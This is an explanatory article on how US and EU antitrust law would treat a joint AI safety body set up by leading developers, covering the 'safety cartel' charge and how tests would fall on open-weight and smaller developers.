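US officials have given companies little guidance on how competitors may collaborate. In December 2024 the government withdrew its guidelines on the subject, which had described some forms of cooperation as legally safe. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comment on new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that they had not issued any by July. One research centre had suggested protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25%, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together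 probably have far more than that.

In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the division wanted America to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies to break the law by sharing information. He was open to new approaches (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In August the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and saw greater antitrust risks in markets such as chips (Casper, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). Neither official explained how the law would treat a safety standard.

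AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Only weeks earlier, the White House had told three of the largest companies to agree on standards. The two positions are compatible, because companies can agree on how to test a model without agreeing to build it more slowly.

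Government oversight would reduce the legal risk as well as the risk of capture. In 2007 the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit over share offerings because the SEC already supervised the conduct. A statute could give an AI body similar protection, while a body with no agency above it would still be subject to ordinary antitrust law. In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least allow them to cooperate.

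The European Commission does not seem to have said how it would treat a safety agreement between AI developers. Under its general 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can help to write it, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A Standards Authority with real penalties would not meet the condition that compliance be voluntary. It would not automatically be illegal, but the companies would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm to competition.

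The EU's treaty rules also specifically mention agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had met to discuss technical matters, which competitors may normally do. The case is especially relevant to a safety body, whose members could break the law by agreeing not to be safer than the common standard.

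### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. He objected to who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect. Cohere competes with these developers, so it has its own interest in the outcome.

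A cartel is ordinarily a group of rivals that agree to charge more or produce less. Common tests, incident reports and certified auditors involve neither kind of agreement. The same companies' calls for a joint slowdown, made in the same month, are closer to what Gomez describes.

Whether the leading AI companies would profit from a slowdown depends on the companies that don't join. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. If the leaders paused training for four months and everyone else carried on, the leaders would save money but lose nearly all of their lead. They would profit from a long pause only if something also held back the cheaper open-weight models. A pause combined with restrictions on those models would therefore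 be much more suspicious than a pause alone.

Some of those restrictions already have the companies' support. OpenAI reportedly favours tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious but thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of the concerns are sincere, but opposes letting the companies form a "safety cartel" and prefers public rules such as the EU's AI Act.

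The companies have some good replies to the charge that they want to control the rules. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, give open-source developers seats on the board and let any organisation qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. Amodei asked for an agency in which Anthropic would have no vote, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted that control. If the Standards Authority starts as planned, its tests will apply to its founders first, while Meta and most open-weight developers stay outside.

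These replies answer the charge better for Hassabis's plan than for the industry-only version. Nobody could strike out an unfair Standards Authority rule, as a government agency can with FINRA's. The founders are also less independent of one another than they look, since Google's parent company owns part of Anthropic. And a developer that stays outside could still lose customers, much as the makers of plastic pipe did, if banks or governments began to buy only certified models.

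### Smaller and open-weight developers

The exemption for models below the frontier is hard to design because the frontier moves. Suppose a model needs a benchmark score of 80 to count as frontier-class in January, so a closed model that scores 82 has to pass the safety tests. By May the best models score 90, and the body raises its threshold to match. An open-weight model that scores 82 is now exempt, although it can do roughly what the January model could and anyone can download it.

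If the body leaves the threshold at 80, it will test the open-weight model, but within a year or so it may also have to test models from many start-ups and universities. Hassabis wants the thresholds to keep pace with AI's abilities, which would protect small developers but leave some models untested even though they are as dangerous as those tested earlier. The body could solve this with two thresholds, a moving one for general ability and a fixed one for particular dangers, such as skill with viruses. A small company would then face a biology test only if its model was good at biology.

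A test that treats open and closed models alike may still affect them differently. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and fix flaws after release. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and many such altered versions are already available, according to Tom's Hardware. A careful tester would therefore have to judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards. A closed model could pass because of its filters while an equally capable open-weight model failed.

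The difference in danger is real, so the unequal result does not prove that the test is unfair. The test would be unfair if it did not account for what people can already get elsewhere. If three models with the same skill in virology are free to download, a fourth adds little risk, and a rule against it would mainly protect the companies that sell closed models. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for jailbreaks already measures how much a technique adds to what an attacker could do without it, and the Standards Authority could assess models the same way.

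Small developers would also need help with the cost. A large company can keep a team to deal with testers and can wait 30 days, while a start-up may have only one product and a few months' money. FINRA has thousands of members to share its costs, but an AI body would have only a few. It could set fees by revenue, much as MLCommons charges small companies a fifth of what large ones pay, and let start-ups use its testing tools free.

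Even without government oversight, the three founders could publish draft thresholds, invite comments and give Cohere and open-weight developers votes on the final version. That would answer much of Gomez's complaint and make the authority easier to defend under competition law.
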